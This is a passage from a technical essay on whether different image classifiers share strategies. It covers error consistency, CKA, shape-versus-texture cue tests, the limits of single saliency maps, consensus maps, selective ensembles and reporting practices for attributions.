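If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they are actually both right on 75 images and both wrong on 15, the observed share is 90%, and $\kappa$ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A $\kappa$ of 0 is what independent errors would give, and $\kappa$ is 1 when both networks misclassify exactly the same images.

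Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. In all three tests, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat better on average, but the highest kappa, 0.79, was between two from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. The researchers concluded that all sixteen seemed to use fairly similar strategies. Such agreement is not inevitable. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, ResNet-50 had a kappa of only 0.07 with people, while people had 0.33 with each other. Later models still make different errors from people, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025).

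Kappa estimates are noisy when there are few images. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that even with 400 images and a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. Geirhos and colleagues had only 160 line drawings, too few to establish that DenseNet-121 agrees better with ResNet-18 than two ResNets agree with each other. Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. If one network is right on 90% of the images and the other on 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, even if the weaker network fails on every image the stronger one gets wrong, so kappa cannot exceed 0.29.

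### Easy, impossible and contested images

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, added the comparison with retrained networks. They trained variants of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the learning rate, the starting weights or the order of the images. One variant differed only through small random differences in the graphics chips' calculations. Kappa between a variant and the original network was about 0.7 whatever they had changed, so a network with another architecture agreed with the original about as well as one that differed only through this randomness. All the networks had accuracies between 66% and 71%, and using VGG-11 or DenseNet-121 as the original network gave the same result.

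This is the best evidence for convergence, because it includes the within-architecture baseline that most map comparisons lack. But much of the agreement comes from images that all the networks get right or all get wrong. In one analysis, all 13 variants were right on the same 48.2% of test images and wrong on another 14.3%, and they differed on the remaining 37.5%. For two networks of average accuracy, a kappa of 0.7 means the same result on about 87% of all images. On the 37.5% where the variants differed, the two networks would agree about 66% of the time, compared with 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of only about 0.3.

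The researchers found a similar division with eleven very different networks, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. When they kept only the contested images, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs. They concluded that differences between networks matter, but that the easy and impossible images hide them. This filtering itself lowers kappa somewhat, because it removes images on which the compared networks agree. Choosing the contested images with a separate set of networks would avoid this.

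Shared errors can also come from the images. In 81% of cases, people shown one easy and one impossible image could tell which was easier for the networks. The impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed an object in an unusual way. Two networks may both fail on such an image for different reasons.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) did find an effect of architecture. It compared a ResNet-50 with other networks of similar ImageNet accuracy (all between 74% and 78%) and measured how often exactly one network of a pair was right. This share was lowest for retrained copies, rose for networks with different settings, then different architectures, then different training objectives, and was highest for networks trained on other large datasets. The range of architectures, which included vision transformers as well as VGG,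 DenseNet and EfficientNet, could explain why the effect was larger than in Meding and colleagues' study. So could differences in settings, which could change along with the architecture.

A network with a different architecture from ResNet-50 tended to be the more confident of the two on images that only it classified correctly, but these images did not belong to particular classes. By contrast, CLIP, which was trained on a separate collection of captioned images, was better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on nature. Averaging the predictions of ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) and a similarly trained relative of CLIP (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy, so the two networks had learned partly different things.

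Two networks with perfect error consistency may still use different strategies. In the earlier example of the forged face, the predictors relied on different eyes but had identical outputs, and therefore identical errors. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps. Low kappa between equally accurate networks is therefore better evidence of different strategies than high kappa is of a shared one.

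### Similar activations, different use

Researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out, the neurons of one have no natural counterparts in the other. Instead, they compare which images each network encodes as similar. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting the average from every column, the linear version is

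$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights or with different widths, where earlier measures failed. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a more recent and broader claim, predicts that networks become more similar as they improve, even with different architectures and data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but says there is no consensus on what the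 representations converge to.

Other results limit the claim. In Mehrer and colleagues' study, retrained copies of one small network had similar representations in the first layer but much less similar ones in the last. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that representations clustered by architecture, but it studied recurrent networks, not image classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared layers of 58 networks with 14 architectures and found that they were always at least as functionally similar on coarse labels as on fine ones. Two networks might therefore be interchangeable for telling dogs from cats but not for telling breeds apart.

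A high CKA may not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a CKA of 0.86 between untrained language models and only 0.61 between trained ones. Image classifiers may behave differently, but comparing their representations still requires an untrained baseline, as comparing maps does.

Similar representations also do not determine which features a network uses for its answer. Suppose two networks both encode the brightness of a scene, with a variance of 10. One also encodes stripes and the other colour, each with a variance of 1, and all three features are uncorrelated. Then

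$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2}=0.99$$

If the final layer of each network ignores brightness, one network's answer depends only on stripes and the other's only on colour. CKA is still high because brightness varies most, even though it doesn't affect either answer.

The final layers can differ in this way even when the features are identical. Re Depaolini and Hasson used ten heads with the same DenseNet-161 backbone, and the heads' Grad-CAM maps often highlighted different pixels.

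Researchers can sometimes examine a network's solution directly. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 transformers trained on a problem in number theory. Their weights differed widely, but pairs of models gave the same answer to 99.2% of the test questions on average. Checks of every model also found the same broad kind of solution, so the models converged in strategy as well as in outputs. But a problem in number theory may offer fewer alternative cues than photographs do.

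### Conflicting cues and removed cues

The best-known claim about the cues that image classifiers use is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, while people favour shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and others based it in 2019 on pictures that combined, for example, the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. As *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes, the test has 1,280 such pictures. If a network gives the shape label $n_s$ times and the texture label $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

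$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape label nor the texture label. A network that gave 100 shape labels and 300 texture labels would have a shape bias of 0.25, even though it gave neither label for the other 880 pictures.

A more basic problem is that the test measures which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it needs each cue in ordinary pictures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this distinction. Suppose a network adds the evidence for each class, with a weight of 1.0 for shape and 1.2 for texture. Given a boat with the texture of a chair, it scores "chair" 1.2 and "boat" 1.0. It chooses the texture class in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0. But if an ordinary picture of a boat loses its texture, the network still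 answers correctly, because "boat" scores 1.0 and every other class scores 0.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also criticise the pictures. The added textures retained colour and parts of outlines, and they filled the background, which strengthened the texture signal. Participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have led them to favour shape.

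Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They tested networks and twenty people on 800 pictures, most of which a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. The table shows accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

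| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
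| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. However, they did not weaken the two cues equally. By their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling may therefore have caused the larger loss partly because it removed more of its cue. The results show that ResNet50 can do without much of the texture, but they are weaker evidence that it relies more on shape than on texture.

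Comparing networks within one column avoids this problem because every network received the same pictures. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but modern training raised the share retained after local shuffling from 0.28 to 0.62, about the level of ConvNeXt and ViT. Training can therefore matter more than architecture. Architecture may still matter, since EfficientNet also had modern training but retained only 0.24. The table doesn't report variation between seeds, and some modern training methods hide or rearrange parts of images, which could prepare a network for shuffled pieces.

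The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three domains. Disrupting shape did the most damage on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images to the loss of texture. Since one architecture can depend on different cues in different domains, the ImageNet results may not apply to detectors of generated images, which the study did not test. The study also compared domains using only ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether other architectures would adapt in the same way.

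Removing a cue can reveal a difference between networks that a saliency map can't. Suppose two networks recognise a tiger from the same patch of fur, one by its orange colour and the other by its stripes. Covering the patch reduces both outputs to zero, so their occlusion maps are identical, but converting the whole picture to greyscale affects only the first network. This conversion doesn't show where the colour mattered, so a researcher could combine the two tests by removing colour only inside the region that both maps highlight.

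A network may rely on a cue in ordinary pictures even if removing that cue causes only a small loss of accuracy, because it may switch to another cue. Recording the change in the network's confidence as well as its accuracy would reveal some of the reliance that accuracy alone misses.

### Agreement and conflict with the maps

The finding that networks make similar errors does not contradict the finding that their maps differ. The two kinds of study also use different images. A map comparison that keeps only images that every network labels the same way will contain mostly easy images, for which the networks may still use different evidence. That filter removes the images the networks disagree on, which are the ones that produce differences in error consistency.

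The results conflict more clearly on whether architecture matters more than the seed. In Meding and colleagues' study, changing the architecture lowered error consistency no more than small hardware differences did. But in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, maps agreed much less across architectures than within one, though the frozen backbones probably explain part of this gap. Measuring errors and maps on the same checkpoints, trained from scratch with several seeds, would show how much of the conflict remains.

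Cue-removal tests support the finding from map and masking studies that training can change a network's strategy even when its architecture stays the same. Jiang, Khorram and Li found more small sufficient regions in a ResNet50 with newer training than in the original, which fits the smaller drop in performance that Burgert and colleagues measured when they shuffled image pieces. Networks with similar drops can still combine evidence differently. ConvNeXt and the newer ResNet50 had similar results in the cue test, but Jiang and colleagues counted about nine times as many sub-explanations for ConvNeXt.

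Cue tests are also better suited than maps to evidence with no particular location. For example, VGG appears to rely on image quality, and blur or noise can affect the whole picture. Researchers could test that reliance by adding controlled amounts of blur and noise separately and comparing how VGG's and ResNet's predictions change.

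## What one network's explanation can stand for

Suppose a detector correctly labels a forged face, and its saliency map highlights the mouth. A researcher might take this as evidence that the checkpoint relies on the mouth, that networks with the same architecture tend to, that any accurate network trained on the same images would, or that forgeries of this kind leave their traces at the mouth. Each claim is broader than the one before and needs more evidence.

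Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that much of the research on explanations confuses two reasons for explaining a model: to check it against a known standard, as an auditor does, and to learn about the world, as a scientist does.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

A claim about one checkpoint requires a saliency map that is faithful to that checkpoint. The saliency method should pass the randomisation test on this architecture, and blurring the mouth should lower the output more than blurring random regions of the same size. Retraining is unnecessary because the claim is only about this network. In the doctors and nurses experiment, for example, the maps helped the researchers find a gender bias in the network they were examining.

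Even a claim this narrow can go wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that models can behave very differently and receive the same attribution, and that models can be identical around an input and receive very different ones. Integrated gradients illustrates both problems. With a single feature $x$, its score is just the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. Suppose the baseline is $x=0$ and the image has $x=1$. Three models all output 1 for the image:

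| Model | Output at the baseline | Effect of slightly increasing $x$ from 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 1 | Output rises exactly as in A | 0 |
| C | 0 | Output falls | 1 |

A and B behave identically near the image but have different scores, while A and C have the same score but respond in opposite ways. To learn how the network responds to a small change, a researcher should make that change and measure the response.

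A claim about an architecture also covers checkpoints that nobody has trained yet, so it needs evidence from several runs under the same training procedure, preferably from independently pretrained backbones. If all the runs share one frozen backbone, the claim extends only to new heads on that backbone. A team that retrains its detector every month could use evidence from repeated runs to predict whether next month's version will still rely on the mouth.

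A claim about any accurate network is harder to support, because a single counterexample refutes it. Researchers need a sample that covers many architectures, seeds and training settings. Suppose they draw thirty networks independently and all of them rely on the mouth. At 95% confidence, up to 9.5% of the networks that the same procedure could produce might not rely on it, since $0.905^{30}\approx0.05$. Checking a dataset for shortcuts is one legitimate use of such a claim. If networks of many kinds all rely on copyright text, the curators can expect the next network to do so too, although one network is enough to show that the text can serve as a shortcut.

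*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes a study of almost equally accurate models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Models that relied less on criminal history relied more on race. So one model in which race is unimportant doesn't show that race is unimportant in the data.

A claim about the task, or about the people who labelled the images, requires evidence from outside the networks. Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting with a question about the world and checking whether even the best possible predictor could answer it. Let $m$ be that predictor, $\hat m$ a trained model, and $g$ the property of interest, such as how the expected output depends on one feature. The expected squared error from using the trained model is

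$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(m)-g(\hat m))^2\big]=\big(g(m)-\mathbb{E}[g(\hat m)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[g(\hat m)]$$

Retraining on new samples of data shows how large the variance is, but not the bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all trained models. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bias is zero when they calculate confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. In their example, they use a neural network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades to estimate how those grades relate to grades in Portuguese. Most of the uncertainty came from the trained model rather than from the limited data used to evaluate it. Even a good estimate would not show that one grade affects the other, only that the two are associated.

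Researchers can test a claim about human judgements more directly. If a network's map of a generated portrait highlights the hands, they can retouch the hands and ask new participants how authentic the picture looks. The map helps by suggesting which region to change.

### The argument from disagreement

The case against using one map to describe the task has four premises:

1. Several networks are equally accurate.
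2. Their saliency maps of the same image differ.
3. The maps differ because the networks rely on different evidence.
4. If networks can perform a task equally well with different evidence, the task does not require the evidence that any one of them uses.

Therefore, no single map shows what the task requires.

Networks that are equally accurate on the test set may not be equally accurate elsewhere. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied policies, which are rules for choosing a series of actions. It used formal verification to confirm that several policies behaved identically in their original environment, although saliency methods gave them different attributions. Their behaviour diverged when conditions changed, and the paper proposes using such changes to judge between explanations. In the forged-face example, a network that relies on the left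 eye would fail on new forgeries that leave a trace only at the right eye. If the task is to detect forgeries in general, the two networks were never equally good at it, but a researcher needs the new forgeries to find out which is better.

Plenty of evidence shows that maps differ between architectures and between training runs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds 93,510 comparisons between tree, linear and neural models. Agreement was 0.92 standard deviations lower between these classes than within them. When the models also shared a data split, the correlation within a class was 1.000. The paper concludes that the class of model, rather than random variation in training, determines the explanation. However, the same-split experiment eliminated training variation by design, so it can't show how large that variation normally is. The paper also acknowledges that neural networks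 disagreed with each other in ways its theorem does not explain. The argument from disagreement works equally well whether the differences come from the model class or the seed.

The third premise is the most doubtful, since maps can differ for reasons other than strategy. In the extreme case, described by Black and colleagues' theorem, two classifiers give every input the same label but have unrelated gradients. Covering any part of any image would therefore affect both labels in the same way. If a strategy consists of the evidence that determines the label, the two classifiers have the same strategy even though their gradient maps are unrelated. The premise needs support from other tests, such as the one that found almost no information beyond image quality in VGG's authenticity predictions but did find such information in other networks' predictions.

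Different maps may also be what a good method should produce. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes that an explanation is robust only if different methods give the same explanation for one model and distinct explanations for distinct models. By this standard, identical maps for networks with different strategies would be a failure. Requiring distinct explanations is too strict when two retrained networks use the same evidence, and the paper mentions a version that would require similar explanations for similar models.

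Getting explanation methods to agree about a network is a separate goal from getting networks to agree with each other. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks on tabular data with a penalty for disagreement between two gradient-based methods. On housing data, agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. They suggest that the penalty may push the network towards a linear model, which would make it easier to explain. Two networks trained this way could still rely on different features.

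The fourth premise is sound if "require" means the task is impossible without that evidence. When one accurate network uses only the left eye and another only the right, neither eye is necessary. The task may still require at least one of them, but it takes more than one map to suggest this. Hancox-Li similarly suggests the competing explanations may be different views of one interaction, in which some features can substitute for others.

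The conclusion therefore holds if the third premise does. If a network is accurate on new images and relies on the left eye, the left eye must contain usable evidence, at least in images of that kind. A single faithful map can show where some of the useful evidence is, but it can't show that other networks need that evidence.

### Auditing a network that will be retrained

An auditor can still use a faithful explanation of a deployed checkpoint. If a detector relies on traces of the file format, that is a defect in the detector, regardless of what other networks rely on.

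But developers replace checkpoints, and as Watson and colleagues point out, users do not expect an incremental update to change an explanation. Black and colleagues tested a very small change, removing a single example from the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting networks shared only 57% of their five most salient pixels. On images of bowel tissue they shared 61%, even though their whole saliency maps were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

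Auditors should therefore name the checkpoint they examined and repeat the audit after every update. The old map remains valid for decisions that the old checkpoint made, so an appeal against a decision from March should use the map from the March checkpoint.

Whether one model's explanation is enough also depends on the audience. Hancox-Li accepts that it may be enough for experienced data scientists, who know that other models were possible. A person refused credit is likely to read the explanation as a justification, and would be misled if a hundred equally good models had different explanations. An organisation could also choose the model whose explanation looks best. In a study that Hancox-Li describes, participants found explanations of a bail model more acceptable when the explanations left out race and gender, although all of them described the model about equally well.

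### Consensus maps

One proposed remedy is to combine the maps of many networks. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, used 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 fine-tuned to recognise bird species. They explained each network with LIME and SmoothGrad. For SmoothGrad, they rescaled each network's map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results. If network $i$ gives pixel $p$ the score $s_i(p)$, and the lowest and highest scores in its map are $a_i$ and $b_i$, the consensus of $n$ networks at that pixel is

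$$C(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i(p)-a_i}{b_i-a_i}$$

The consensus matched the outline of the bird better than any individual network's map did. A consensus of about fifteen networks matched it nearly as well as a consensus of all 85. Networks whose maps were closer to the consensus tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.88 to 0.91 on the bird images.

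These results show that the consensus locates the object well, but they don't show what the networks rely on. Averaging removes noise that differs between maps, so it could improve the match even if no network used the whole bird. The researchers also note that their images usually contain one main object and that they included only networks that perform well. They squared the LIME scores before averaging, so a region that counts for the label in half the networks and against it in the other half can score as highly as one that counts for it in all of them.

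A consensus explanation can also hide a minority strategy. Suppose nine of ten equally accurate networks rely on a bird's head and the tenth relies on its wing. The average map gives the head 0.9 and the wing 0.1, so a map of the most salient region shows only the head. Yet the tenth network is just as accurate without relying on the head, so the head isn't necessary. The average also depends on which networks are included, and adding twenty more that rely on the wing would reverse the result even if the images stayed the same.

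A unanimous vote also doesn't prove that the evidence is appropriate. If most of the seabird photographs show water, all the networks may use the water. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that considering several models can bring attributions closer to the ground truth, but this depends on the models not sharing an error. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines the explanations of three kinds of model on tabular data, treats agreement between them as a sign that an explanation is robust, though a robust explanation can still describe a shortcut that all the models share.

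### Ensembles that abstain

Black and colleagues instead combine the networks into one classifier, a selective ensemble. Each network votes for a label, and the ensemble abstains if a statistical test finds that the most popular label's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With ten networks and two competing labels, the ensemble returns the majority label if the vote is nine to one (p = 0.02) but abstains if it is eight to two (p = 0.11).

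The researchers trained 200 networks on each of two image collections, changing only the seed, and compared ensembles drawn from them. When two selective ensembles of ten or more networks both labeled an image, they always gave it the same label. On Fashion-MNIST, ensembles of ten abstained on 5.9% of the images and ensembles of twenty on 3.6%. On the bowel tissue images, the rates were 3.2% and 1.9%.

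To explain an ensemble, they averaged its members' gradient maps for the majority label. Across their mostly tabular datasets, ensembling roughly doubled agreement between attributions on key measures.

An ensemble has an advantage over a consensus map if the ensemble is also the deployed system. When an ensemble outputs the average of its members' scores, its gradient is exactly the average of their gradients, so the averaged map describes the deployed system. This is only approximately true of a selective ensemble, because a small change in one member's score usually leaves the vote unchanged. Re Depaolini and Hasson avoided this problem by masking images and measuring the output of their authenticity ensemble directly. Greater stability does not protect an ensemble against a bias that all its members share.

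### Reporting the spread

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) investigated what averaging leaves out by training 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models used 100 data splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, but in none for weakly regularised ones.

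Bensmail then simulated researchers who try a range of regularisation strengths, average the explanations, and publish the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports. On average, 41 of the 50 published genes matched those of some single model, but which model depended mostly on where the researcher had centred the range. In 43 of the 50 reports, the list also combined genes from both kinds of model more fully than any model the researcher had fitted. Selecting the genes that recurred most often, instead of averaging, did not prevent the loss of HMGCS2.

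When a published biomarker analysis was refit on 20 resamples of its data, no gene in the averaged 50-gene list appeared in all 20 refits. The refit closest to that list contained only 23 of its genes.

To make such problems visible, Bensmail proposes reporting a list's provenance. If $P$ is the published list and $T_i$ is the list from model $i$, provenance is the largest share of $P$ found in any one model's list:

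$$\mathrm{prov}(P)=\max_i\frac{|P\cap T_i|}{|P|}$$

The same measure would work for the most salient pixels of a consensus map. If half the networks rely on the left eye and half on the right, the top pixels of the average may be split equally between the eyes, giving a provenance of 0.5. In the bird example, however, provenance is 1 because nine networks rely on the head, even though the tenth network's strategy doesn't show in the average. As Bensmail acknowledges, a list that matches one model can still misrepresent the others. Researchers should therefore also group similar maps and show one from each group.

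The gene study used linear models, so its figures do not apply to image classifiers. But in its one test of a neural network retrained with different seeds, a minority of runs had attributions that pointed in the opposite direction. Those runs may not have used a different strategy, because the attributions explained the raw score of one class and not the difference between the two class scores.

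### Fixing the concepts before training

Another option is to train a network so that its decisions pass through named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. They then inserted a module between the main part of the network and its output layer. Each possible output's score is an exact sum of contributions from the known concepts and a remainder the library does not cover.

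The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. An image classifier could use the same principle, with concepts such as "blurred edge at the mouth" or "mismatched eye colour".

Fixed concepts would make retrained networks easier to compare, because researchers could check whether each named concept contributes equally in every run. But the networks could still use different strategies. If two concepts always occur together in the training images, one network may give all the weight to the first and another to the second, as with the two eyes. Networks could also detect the same concept from different pixels, and the remainder could contain further differences.

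### What to report with a saliency map

An author who publishes a saliency map should state which of the four claims it supports, and provide the following details:

- The checkpoint, including its architecture, pretrained weights, training data and seed, and how the author chose it from the networks available.
- The saliency method, the layer, the output it explains, and whether the map keeps negative scores.
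- The results of the randomisation test and the comparison with random maps on the same network.
- How the author chose the images, since a few striking examples may not be typical.
- For a claim about more than one checkpoint, the number of training runs, what varied between them, and their range of accuracy. The author should show the full distribution of agreement within and between architectures, along with the baseline from different images.
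- For an averaged map, which networks contributed, how the author rescaled their scores, the provenance of the most salient region, and an example of any minority pattern.
- For a claim about the task or human judgement, the results of an experiment that changed the highlighted evidence and measured the effect on new data or new participants.

Even when maps from different networks agree closely, they need to be described carefully. Apicella and colleagues interpret similar maps as a sign that networks associate a prediction with similar evidence, but make no causal claim about the networks' internal mechanisms. A caption such as "Grad-CAM map for one ResNet-50 checkpoint" is accurate without further experiments, but "the regions that reveal a forgery" is a claim about the task and would need them.
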